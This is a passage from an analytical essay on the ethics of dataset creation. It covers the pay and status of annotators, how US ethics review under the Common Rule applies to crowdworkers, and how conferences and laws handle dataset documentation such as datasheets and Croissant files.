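The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to improve a dataset by hiring a more varied group of annotators, because strict instructions would leave those annotators little room to change the labels. Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, asked AI practitioners about annotator diversity in 16 interviews and a survey of 44 people. The practitioners had thoughtful ideas about diversity but rarely designed their projects around it, which they blamed on practical obstacles, including how little they knew about the way annotators were hired.

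The client's control is incomplete, since a company can dictate seven ethnicity categories without knowing who applies them. The outsourcing firm keeps annotators from learning the purpose of the labels, and may also keep the client from learning about the annotators. Without that information, requesters fall back on assumptions. According to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), they hold naive ideas about who the workers are and what they can do, and rely on improvised qualification tests that fail to respect workers' expertise.

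### Why data work comes second

Interviewers can also ask developers about motives that published papers leave unclear. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people building AI for purposes such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in four African countries. The interviewees understood that good data mattered and showed strong moral commitment to the people their systems would affect, but their projects still had problems, which often appeared long after the original mistake.

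| Source of the trouble | Share of the 53 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions were messier than the training data | 54.7% | Bad weather moved a traffic camera slightly, and the model missed violations |
| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% | Rangers rejected a model's predictions of poaching, and it turned out that most attacks were missing from its data |
| The people collecting data had other priorities | 32.1% | A GPS app recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
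| Organisations kept poor records | 20.8% | A medical robotics team lost four months of data |

Sambasivan and colleagues call these chains of problems "data cascades" and report a "92% prevalence", meaning that 92% of the participants had experienced at least one, not that 92% of AI projects suffer from them. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and interviewed each person for about 75 minutes about data quality and its effects, which is probably long enough for most engineers to think of one example.

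Participants explained that papers about new models brought them citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and earned little reward. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling. University courses had trained participants on clean, ready-made datasets, but 74% had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared for it.

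The people who recorded the data had even less to gain. One founder of an Indian startup described a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month and had once collected good data, but gave up because the salary never rose. Paying more did not reliably solve the problem. Some developers said that field workers had invented data when paid for each task, and that high payments could lead people to collect too much of the same thing.

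Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed developers but not the health workers, who might have described the same behaviour differently. One Indian researcher acknowledged that a clinician who spends a long time typing in data is not paying attention to the patient, and that this "has a human cost". A nurse whose data collection seems careless to a developer may have decided to put the patient first.

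### Time, money, credit and scale

Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset meant to be fair. These people had shown that they cared about fairness, so indifference probably doesn't explain their compromises.

One interviewee had spent two years downloading files by hand because the sources did not allow automatic collection. Another, asked about obstacles, laughed and said "Money?!" Experts and fair wages are expensive, and so is upkeep, which this person thought no university or company wanted to fund year after year. Several complained about a lack of credit, and one called data "kind of a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research. The interviews took place between November 2023 and March 2024, more than two years after NeurIPS opened its track for datasets, so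 the track had evidently not solved the problem of credit.

Dataset size was a less obvious obstacle. One participant doubted that anyone would train a model on a fair dataset unless it was very large, and very large datasets are the hardest to check. Some therefore made small datasets for testing models instead of training them. Sony, which funded these interviews, did this with FHIBE.

Some participants used categories they considered wrong, such as the two genders recorded in most medical data, because nothing better was available. Others wanted to preserve disagreement among annotators but expected reviewers to treat low agreement as a sign of poor data. A majority label in a published dataset may therefore reflect the maker's guess about what reviewers would accept, much as the quality analyst in Buenos Aires guessed at what someone else wanted.

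Dataset makers have an interest in blaming money and reviewers rather than themselves, and some omissions cost nothing to correct. But the interviews suggest a better excuse than lack of space for leaving out annotators' pay. One participant asked the company supplying the annotators what it paid them and could not get exact figures because they were confidential. Another said the supplier's platform made it difficult to hear from the workers directly. Makers who cannot get pay figures could still report that the supplier refused to provide them.

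### From outsourcing firms to specialists

In 2025 and 2026, the people doing this work range from freelancers who draw boxes around objects to doctors, lawyers and programmers paid by AI companies to write and grade answers to hard questions. Companies have turned to specialists partly because language models can now do much of the simpler labelling, and partly because ordinary annotators often can't tell whether a model's answer to such a question is right.

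Some of the worst accounts of conditions at outsourcing firms come from campaigns. *Dual roles in the Data Workers Inquiry project* is an advocacy piece by a data worker who is also a researcher on the project, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. It discusses two reports from Kenya. Both mention women who were sexually assaulted and whose employers then told them to keep quiet. One woman worked every day alongside the man who had raped her. Workers also said that they had to work unpaid hours or risk losing their jobs.

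These are serious allegations, but a campaign tends to hear from people with grievances, so its reports cannot show how common such treatment is. Academic fieldwork probably understates it, because a firm that mistreats its workers has good reason to refuse researchers access. Miceli and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements with both companies, and the researcher who spent 160 hours observing two annotation centres for *Making Data Work Count* (2023) needed permission from their headquarters. If the Kenyan accounts are accurate, they also help explain why annotators so rarely challenge a client's categories, since people who can lose their jobs for declining unpaid work are unlikely to argue about ethnicity labels.

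Specialists are in a much stronger position. One dataset maker whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology data and still struggled to find any. That is more than 40 times the Buenos Aires wage, though the comparison is rough because the countries and years differ. A doctor with other work can turn down a badly designed task. Team leaders also cannot overrule a radiologist on whether a shadow is a fracture as easily as they can overrule an annotator on whether an SUV is a car.

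This gives specialists more say over individual labels, but not necessarily over what the labels are for. If the form offers only "fracture" and "no fracture", a radiologist who thinks a tiny crack needs no treatment has no option that fits, much like an annotator in Sofia looking at a face that fits none of the seven ethnicities. Sambasivan and colleagues found that developers mostly used experts to collect data or to work out why a model had failed, and seldom involved them from beginning to end. The rangers knew that the model was predicting poaching in the wrong places, but the developers learned this only after deploying it.

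Requesters also decide which knowledge counts as expertise. One dataset maker said that people label the building styles of their own region much better than outsiders do. An outsourcing firm may already employ such people at its ordinary rate, but a client who cannot find out who the annotators are cannot send them pictures of buildings from their region. Google's safety experts, by contrast, wrote the guidelines that annotators applied to chatbot conversations. Their jobs gave them a say in what "unsafe" meant, which a specialist hired only to apply the guidelines would not have had, however much they knew.

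## Why ethics review seldom reaches datasets

Annotators who dislike a client's categories can rarely do much about them, and people in scraped photographs usually don't know that the dataset exists. An outside committee could object on behalf of both groups. American universities already have ethics boards that can order changes to a study or block it, but the federal definition of research that these boards must review excludes most datasets.

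### The test in the Common Rule

US federal departments share a policy on research with people, known as the Common Rule. It covers research that a department conducts, supports or regulates, so a company that pays for its own dataset is usually outside it. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher does one of two things:

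- collects information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that is traceable to the person.

The answer differs for three common kinds of dataset work.

| Project | Contact with the person | Information about the person | Human-subjects research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public photographs | No | Yes, but rarely private | Usually not, and exempt if it is |
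| Paying annotators to label objects | Yes | No, it is about the objects | Usually not |
| Studying annotators' opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often exempt |

Suppose a federally funded team scrapes the wedding photograph that Jordan published on Flickr. The team never contacts the guest, so the picture can trigger ethics review only if it is private information. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect nobody to be watching or recording, or if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay unpublished. The guest knew a photographer was at work, but might argue that the pictures were for the couple's album.

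Even if a board agreed with the guest, the team could rely on an exemption for publicly available information. The exemption does not depend on who published the picture or whether the person in it consented. It also applies to research involving children, so it would apparently cover CommonPool's picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed.

Federal agencies must consult experts on re-identification and reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years. Better face recognition could make almost any clear photograph identifiable. But public photographs would still not come under review, because the exemption covers identifiable information too.

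A model's inferences about people are harder to classify. Researchers who label a named Twitter user as depressed have arguably generated private information, and the label is not public even if the posts are. A board could reasonably ask to review such work, although the definition of private information does not mention inferences.

A team that pays annotators to mark the chairs in a photograph interacts with living people and uses what they supply. But the label "chair" is information about furniture, not about the annotators. On a literal reading of the definition, the annotators are therefore not human subjects, even if the team pays them badly.

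Sap and colleagues, by contrast, asked annotators about their politics and racial attitudes and compared the answers with their ratings. Because that information was about the annotators, they count as human subjects. Surveys are often exempt, for example if researchers record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants. Anonymity matters here because someone could lose their job if their score for racist beliefs were published.

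Whether an annotator's judgment falls under ethics review can depend on how it is used. If a university team uses a judgment of the pothole comment only to train a model, it counts as information about the comment, but if the team uses it to compare liberal and conservative annotators, it counts as information about the annotator. The task, the pay and any distress from reading abuse are the same in both cases.

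### From a worker or about a worker

Ethics boards disagree on how to treat annotators who label things. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, compare several boards' published guidance. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things, such as cafeteria menus, might not count as human-subjects research. Loyola University's board counts any study that involves interaction with participants and leads to publication, whatever the information is about.

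Kaushik and colleagues favor the narrower reading. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. Giving the same task to crowdworkers should not change its classification, so the crowdworkers are extra members of the research team. On the broader reading, every laboratory assistant who passes information to a colleague would be a human subject, which Kaushik and colleagues call absurd.

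This argument works well for part-of-speech labels, one of their examples, because a researcher and a crowdworker should usually give the same answer. It is weaker for toxicity ratings, which Sap and colleagues found can depend strongly on annotators' own beliefs. These ratings are therefore partly information about the rater, even if the requester only wants to know about the post.

Kaushik and colleagues think annotators should still be protected, but by the rules on employment and workplace safety. That is sensible in principle, but the freelancers in Sofia and the workers in Kenya show how little such rules may help when a requester hires people through an outsourcing firm in another country.

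They also describe a gap that opens when one team collects data and another analyses it. Three teams had crowdworkers write examples for language datasets, trained models on them, and released the data with an anonymous code for each worker. These teams interacted with the workers but did not study them. Geva and colleagues later used the codes to study the workers. They found that models trained on some workers' examples did not generalise to examples by others, and they trained models to predict which worker had written a text. Geva's team had no contact with the workers and did not know their names. The collection and the analysis may not have needed ethics review when done separately, although a single team that did both would have needed it.

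The anonymous codes protect workers from embarrassing findings, but not from poor treatment by the original teams, who may not have warned them about upsetting material or let them stop. A team could also exploit this gap by collecting the data under one protocol and analysing an anonymised copy under another.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to "uses, studies, or analyzes" in the definition of a human subject. They admit that this would not cover a team that keeps its data to itself, so they also want boards to consider related studies together. But machine-learning researchers often think of their questions only after seeing the data, so they would find it hard to tell a board about them in advance. The amendment would also leave it unclear whether an anonymous code attached to someone's sentences is information about that person. The government does not seem to have adopted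 the amendment, since a Congressional Research Service brief (2026) still gives the 2018 definition.

### What papers report

Given such a narrow test, it is unsurprising that few papers about datasets mention an ethics board. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched language-processing papers for phrases such as "review board" and "consent form". They report that fewer than 0.8% of all papers since 2006 had sought approval, and fewer than 1.3% of those since 2016. The search overcounted slightly, because 29 of the 210 papers it found up to 2019 mentioned a consent form but no board.

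That 0.8% is a share of all papers, including those on grammar or algorithms that involved no participants, so it does not measure how many researchers broke a rule. A more useful figure is that 1 of the 42 papers in the datasets and evaluation track at the 2020 ACL conference had approval. Santy and colleagues also closely read 58 of the papers with approvals. Of these, 24 had approval for collecting data and 20 for annotation, but only 7 for scraping and 1 for reusing an existing dataset. The Common Rule would produce much the same pattern, though not all the authors worked in the United States.

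Ethics review is better measured as a share of the papers that used crowdworkers. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 such papers at three language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Kaushik and colleagues report that 14 of these (2%) described review or exemption by an ethics board. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) report in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* that 17% mentioned payment. Newer counts by Kunilovskaya and colleagues show that reporting on pay has since improved.

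Hawkins and Mittelstadt made similar counts for NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. For comparison, they looked at psychology journals and CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, where researchers have studied people for longer.

| Crowdsourcing papers | Mention an ethics board | Mention pay | Mention a board, among papers that study behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 15 of 143 | 35 of 143 | 10 of 22 |
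| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 6 of 128 | 13 of 128 | 0 of 9 (to 2021) |
| CHI, 2022 | 28 of 66 | 49 of 66 | 23 of 49 |
| Psychology journals, 2021 | 193 of 268 | 173 of 268 | 186 of 254 |

Psychology papers mention review boards about seven times as often as NeurIPS papers do. But 95% of the psychology papers studied how participants behave, compared with 15% of those at NeurIPS, where most crowdworkers judged the output of models. Among the NeurIPS papers that did study behaviour, 45% mentioned a board, which is about the same as at CHI but well below psychology's 73%. Only 5 of the other 121 NeurIPS papers (4%) mentioned one. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the type of work, and many of the papers that mention no board needed no review. The type of work does not excuse leaving out pay, because everyone who hires crowdworkers has to decide what to pay them.

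Some authors may also have had approval without reporting it. Santy and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, based on their own experience and conversations with colleagues. Lonni Besançon and Tobias Isenberg, who work on data visualisation, have had the opposite experience. Publishers and institutions investigated some of Besançon's papers that lacked ethics statements, and cleared them. The researchers had either followed the relevant procedure without reporting it or worked somewhere that had no such procedure.

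*More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) checked 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a visualisation conference. Of the 189 that involved human participants, 26 (13.8%) reported both informed consent and either ethics approval or an exemption. Only six of those 26 also gave an approval number. The 63% in the title is the share of all 255 papers that involved participants but lacked one or both statements; among papers with participants, the share is 86%. The papers with missing statements broke the publisher's reporting rules, but Besançon and Isenberg stress that this does not show the research was unethical or unapproved. The same caution applies to the image datasets, whose makers mentioned an ethics board for 5 of the 100 that contained people.

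A stated ethics approval doesn't prove that a study was properly reviewed. Besançon helped investigate a medical research institute whose researchers had given the same approval number in more than 248 papers, on different populations and in different countries.

### What conferences ask

Conferences can require answers from authors whom the Common Rule does not cover. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 with questions about pay and ethics boards, and Hawkins and Mittelstadt's counts suggest that the pay question led more authors to report pay. Among crowdsourcing papers, 4 of 34 reported it in 2020 and 26 of 48 did in 2021. The share mentioning a board barely changed, from 6 of 34 to 9 of 48. ICLR's code of ethics, also from 2021, asked authors to report on board review but not pay. At ICLR, 2 of 23 papers mentioned a board in 2020, 1 of 40 in 2021 and 3 of 24 in 2022.

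These numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because an author who hired crowdworkers always has a wage to report but may have had no reason to contact an ethics board.

Authors answer each question on the 2026 NeurIPS checklist with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Those who release a dataset should discuss whether and how they obtained consent. Those who used crowdworkers have to say whether the paper includes the full instructions and details of pay. Another question covers risks to participants and approval by an ethics board. The conference rejects papers without a checklist and publishes the answers alongside accepted papers.

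The NeurIPS code of ethics goes further than the Common Rule. It expects anyone who makes a dataset from real people's data, including scraped photographs, to ask those people for explicit consent or explain why this was impossible (NeurIPS, 2026). But a team that has downloaded several million pictures of strangers can truthfully say it had no way to reach them, so the requirement may change little for the largest datasets.

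NeurIPS's rules on pay are inconsistent. Its code of ethics requires at least the minimum rate where the work takes place, but its guide to the checklist refers authors to the minimum wage "in your country". An American team that hired annotators in Buenos Aires could satisfy the code by paying the Argentine minimum, which is far below the US minimum that the guide refers to.

Reviewers can see the checklist answers but do not have to act on them. NeurIPS tells them that "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. If they suspect a breach of the ethics code, they can send the paper to ethics reviewers, who can comment on it but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language-processing conferences, says its checklist covers what reviewers often ask about, including annotation protocols and board approval. This suggests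 that some reviewers care about the answers, but it does not show that the answers affect their decisions.

NeurIPS could fairly easily test whether the answers about pay and consent affect whether reviewers flag a paper, because it already runs randomised experiments on its own reviewing. It could hide the answers from half of the reviewers and compare how often each half flags papers. An ethics board approves these experiments, which gives reviewers a protection that the annotators behind the papers often lack.

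### For and against the boards

Conference reviewers see a dataset after its makers have collected it, when any harm to annotators or data subjects may already have happened. An institutional review board can refuse permission before collection begins. The Common Rule requires the board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution.

There is some evidence that boards use these powers. Besançon and Isenberg cite a study of a clinical trial at several hospitals, in which boards asked for changes to procedures and consent forms. They also cite research showing that different boards' requests are rarely consistent. Approval is also of limited use unless somebody checks afterwards whether researchers comply. The makers of DukeMTMC, for example, broke their board's terms.

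The usual complaint is that boards slow down harmless work. A board would discover little in a project that labels chairs, and the Common Rule partly allows for this by letting one experienced member approve certain low-risk studies. Kaushik and colleagues say that confirming an exemption usually takes less work and time than a full review, but they give no figures. They also say that only a board can confirm an exemption. The passage they cite contains no such rule, though a university can adopt one.

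The present boundary is hard to defend on grounds of risk. A study of how people solve puzzles is human-subjects research, though usually exempt, while a job reading violent threats may not count at all. A better rule for annotation would depend on what the annotators must look at. Federal agencies could try such a rule without changing the definition of a human subject, because the Common Rule lets them extend its requirements to research it doesn't otherwise cover.

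Extending the rule would not help with harm to groups. Under the rule, boards weighing risks and benefits should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing DukeMTMC could consider the students the cameras would film, but was not supposed to consider people who would never appear in the footage, such as the Uyghurs whom later surveillance programmes targeted.

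This limit has a sensible purpose. Without it, a board could block a study of the minimum wage because its members disliked the policy the results might support. But people make datasets so that others can build things with them, and critics of face datasets worry mostly about the effects that the limit excludes from review.

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, treats public data differently. According to Santy and colleagues, one of its core concerns is the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one people consented to. Andrews and colleagues point out that the law also protects the wedding guest's rights over their own face. Under the GDPR, then, researchers cannot assume they may use a photograph just because it is public.

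### Clearance and reflexive review

Ethical clearance is a committee's permission to carry out a study, sometimes with conditions. It mainly concerns how researchers treat the people they study. In a reflexive review, dataset makers examine their own assumptions and interests, and may then change their categories or drop the project.

The Sofia project with seven ethnicities shows how little an ethics board's questions overlap with questions about a dataset's categories. A board with authority over the project might have asked whether the people in the photographs had agreed and, if it counted the freelancers as subjects, what they earned. It could then have approved the project with the list of ethnicities unchanged, because none of the Common Rule's criteria for approval concerns where categories come from. Boards are supposed to have members of varied race, gender and cultural background,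 and one of them might have noticed that no category fitted most of the annotators. But that member would have had to present the omission as a risk to a research subject for the board to refuse the project over it.

Makers can also examine their own assumptions and still treat people badly. The newspaper's editors might spend a month debating whether sarcasm is toxic and record everyone's view, then pay annotators less than the minimum wage to read threats without warning them first.

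Clearance could even discourage reflection, if a team that has satisfied a board assumes that its dataset raises no further ethical questions. Readers could similarly take "exempt" in a paper to mean that a committee found the dataset acceptable, when it means only that the study fell into a category with lighter requirements or none. Quite possibly, nobody on the board saw the list of labels.

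## Documentation for datasets and whether it changes practice

Dataset makers can publish their list of labels and explain where it came from without a board's permission. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for documenting why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. Supporters hope that makers will fill in the forms, that readers will notice problems, and that somebody will change the dataset or decline to use it. There is plenty of evidence that makers fill in the forms, a little that readers notice more, and hardly any that datasets change as a result.

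### What each form covers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions for dataset makers follow the order of the work: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues recommend that makers read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer each group at the relevant stage. They oppose automating the answers because they want makers to think about them. The datasheet is also meant to help people decide whether a dataset suits their needs.

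Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by trying them on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other questions. After lawyers commented, the researchers also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones, such as whether the makers had notified the people in the data. These changes probably produce more answers, but they let a maker complete the form without describing anything as an ethical decision.

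In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, in which the makers of a language dataset describe the variety of language it contains and the people who produced it. Bender and Friedman also saw value in recording the annotators' native language or social class. A data statement for the newspaper's comments might show that most annotators grew up in a different country from the commenters, which could affect whether the annotators read "clown" as an insult or a mild joke.

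Dataset nutrition labels are for data scientists choosing between datasets. The labels highlight a dataset's "ingredients" and carry alerts about licences and possible harms (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*). Data Cards summarise the main facts people need during a project. Google published an early one with its Open Images dataset, and Gebru and colleagues call it a lightweight datasheet.

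*Croissant* (2024) describes a machine-readable file format that lists a dataset's contents and structure, so that search engines can find the dataset and machine-learning tools can load it. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) adds fields for the annotation platform, the instructions, the number of labels per item and the annotators' demographics. If these fields are filled in, a researcher could search many collections for toxicity datasets with at least ten annotators per comment, which would be very slow if the information were scattered through papers.

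### A datasheet for "toxic" comments

Suppose the newspaper finishes its dataset and fills in a datasheet. The table gives invented answers to eight of Gebru and colleagues' questions, which are shortened here. The last column notes what each answer shows or hides about the newspaper's values.

| Question | The newspaper's answer | Value choice |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you make the dataset? | To train software that flags comments for moderators | Hidden: the mayor's office had complained about ridicule |
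| Is it a sample? | 20,000 comments from our archive, half chosen at random and half reported by readers | Exposed: readers who report comments influenced what went in |
| Is there a label? | "Toxic" or "not toxic" | Hidden: why ridicule counts as toxic |
| How did you do the labelling? | Five annotators per comment, with a majority vote | Hidden: how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss |
| Are there errors or noise? | Annotators disagreed on 31% of comments | Exposed: the newspaper treats disagreement as error |
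| Who did the work, and what did you pay them? | 40 freelancers, at $15 an hour | Exposed: the pay. Hidden: editors dismissed six others whose test answers differed from their own |
| Did the people in the data consent? | We did not ask. The website's terms allow reuse | Exposed: the newspaper considered legal permission enough |
| What should nobody use it for? | Measuring what the public finds toxic | Exposed: the standard is the newspaper's own |

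Every answer is true, and a reviewer would find no gaps, but the answers don't explain why the pothole comment counts as toxic. Gebru and colleagues' list has no question about who chose the categories or which others they considered. The question about errors could even make matters worse by encouraging the newspaper to report a dispute over sarcasm as noise.

The comparison with electronics also fails here because the newspaper and its readers may not agree on what "toxic" means, whereas a capacitor's manufacturer and buyers agree on what a volt is, and international standards specify how to test the part. A description of the labels is therefore less useful to a buyer than a voltage rating is.

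The newspaper could volunteer more. Under "Is there a label?" it might write that it counts ridicule as toxic because officials had complained, that two of its five editors disagreed, and that 1,400 of the 6,000 toxic comments would have been labeled "not toxic" without this rule. To get the last figure, it would have to pay annotators to label comments with and without the rule. This answer would be far more useful to another newspaper, but it would take much more work than the form requires.

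### How many makers fill in the forms

The largest count of documented datasets comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a dataset card, the site's own form of documentation, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, so 30.9% of the datasets had some documentation.

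The situation was better for most users than this figure suggests, because the documented datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the cards with any text, 86% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets nobody had downloaded. The count can't show whether good cards attract users or makers of popular datasets have more reason to write them.

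A card could be complete and still contain very little about values. In the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1% of the text, or about 21 words in a card of 1,000. Yang, Liang and Zou checked only whether each section had some content, so one sentence would apparently have been enough. Length is an imperfect measure, since describing 30 data fields takes a lot of room, while a maker can admit a serious bias in one line. But 21 words would be too few to explain what a newspaper means by "toxic" and why.

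Dataset makers wrote more than the template required when it helped people use the data. A third of the dataset cards had a usage section, which was not in the template.

Conferences seem to have more influence than a website's template. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* reports that authors also documented the speech context of language datasets more often in NeurIPS's datasets track (72%) than in data journals (17%). NeurIPS had encouraged the use of data statements, among other formats.

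*Croissant Baker* (2026) found a retrievable Croissant file for 426 of the 497 papers (85.7%) in the 2025 NeurIPS track. Most of the papers without a file were among the 72 that gave no public address for their data. All but two of the other 425 had one. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* indicates that NeurIPS had made structured metadata compulsory that year, so a conference can evidently get almost everyone to supply a file.

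It's less clear what those files contain. The count includes any file that software could fetch, even if nobody had filled in the fields on annotators. Papers still rarely report annotators' age or gender, so many of those fields may well be empty.

### Whether readers notice more

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers see ethical problems. She gave 23 engineers a problem to work on for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. In the problem, a jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs that Boyd had selected from FFHQ, the collection of faces mentioned earlier, so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.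 Afterwards, Boyd interviewed everyone, leaving her direct question about ethics until the end.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The difference between seven and four is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have spoken up in either group, a random split would still have put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

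The effect is somewhat more believable given what the engineers were looking at when they first raised an issue. Of the seven with a datasheet who raised one, four did so while reading the datasheet, two of them at a passage explaining that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication. The other three did so while looking at the photographs or the description of the problem, which both groups had, as did all four engineers without a datasheet who raised an issue. The shared materials therefore prompted a similar proportion of each group.

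One engineer began by skipping through the datasheet and joking about not caring, but then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effect on the people in it. The answer was no. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said. Learning that nobody had done the analysis was apparently enough to change how the engineer saw the task.

Once Boyd asked about ethics, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one ethical issue. The only person who never named one had a datasheet but hadn't read it. So the engineers mostly knew about these problems already, and the datasheet seems to have reminded them. Boyd suggests that asking engineers about ethics during a project might achieve a good deal, and it would take much less work than writing a datasheet.

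The test conditions were also favourable. Boyd wrote the datasheet herself and said in it that the data came from a website whose users were mostly white and male. The study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when bias and policing were constantly in the news. A reader of the newspaper's datasheet would have a harder task, because it doesn't mention ridicule.

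### What practitioners find unworkable

People who make datasets in ordinary jobs tend to write much less about them than Boyd did. Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer Gebru and colleagues' 51 questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. Of the 11 datasheets they analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Many people answered the first part of a question but ignored the request to explain. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for.

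Most of the practitioners liked the idea of documentation, but for practical reasons, such as helping new colleagues or avoiding interruptions. They did not connect the questions with fairness or harm until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. They mainly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and seldom whether using it was a good idea. One complained, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

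Other difficulties came from how companies organise the work. Ten of the 14 chose data that arrived continuously, so questions such as how many items the dataset contains had no fixed answer. People who received data late in the process often did not know how it was collected. Only one of the 14 asked a colleague to confirm an answer, while others left blanks or wrote that they were unsure. A dataset maker who buys labels from an outsourcing firm would presumably leave even more blanks.

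Many participants wanted software to fill in the answers, but Heger and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat one purpose of the form. Automation also favours the least disputed facts, because software can fill in a dataset's size, date and licence but not the newspaper's reason for deciding that ridicule was toxic. Croissant files may have spread so successfully partly because much of their content needs little thought.

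The exercise was not a fair trial of datasheets. Participants received all the questions in a 15-page document after the datasets already existed, although Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and starting before collecting data. Participants also had no obligation to answer well. But Heger's team included two of the inventors of datasheets, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

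Boyd found that a frank datasheet may help its readers, but Heger and colleagues found that most people do not write frank datasheets, at least when nobody requires them to. Heger and colleagues themselves note that Boyd's research assumed good documentation.

### Whether datasets change

Boyd's engineers considered different responses to the problems they noticed. Four considered replacing the photographs with a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. If datasheets made no difference, all four would have had one by chance about 4% of the time, but this is one of many patterns Boyd could have found in the interviews. One engineer without a datasheet considered the more drastic step of stopping the project.

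Many engineers wanted to correct the racial and gender balance, but they had different targets. Some wanted the photographs to match the shop's customers, and some wanted equal numbers from each group. Others wanted to match the population of the United States, or to use whatever mixture made the software equally accurate for everyone. One suggested matching the population of criminals, which would make the data reflect past policing. The engineers could learn about the imbalance from the datasheet, but they still had to choose among these standards themselves.

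Nobody in the study had to carry out a plan, so it provides no evidence about real datasets. The changes to ImageNet and the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, described earlier, had other causes.

The closest example from a company is a team, interviewed by Heger and colleagues, that had trouble with a model because nobody had recorded where its training data came from. One member called the data very useful but useless without that record. The team then began writing its own short datasheets, mainly about the origin of data. This changed the team's practice, but the motive was to avoid wasting data, and a record of origin would not show whose idea of toxicity the labels follow.

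Researchers could directly test whether reading the questions early has the effect that Gebru and colleagues hope for. A funder could ask a random half of the teams it supports to answer the questions before collecting data and the other half to answer them afterwards. Independent reviewers could then compare each team's plans for consent, pay and categories with its finished dataset. If reading the questions early does have that effect, the teams that answered beforehand should revise their plans more often.

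### What the law requires

Companies that prefer to disclose nothing can ignore voluntary forms, but two recent laws apply to some of these companies. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary and calls it a "common minimal baseline".

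The form has three sections, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In the first, the provider identifies itself and its model and states the kinds and amount of data used. In the second, it lists its sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider dealt with copyright holders' objections to data mining and with illegal content.

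None of these sections covers annotators, their instructions or the categories they used, which reflects the law's main purpose of helping people enforce copyright, privacy and similar rights. If a company named Flickr as a source, Jordan and the wedding guest would at least know they had reason to ask questions, but an annotator who objected to a category would get no such help.

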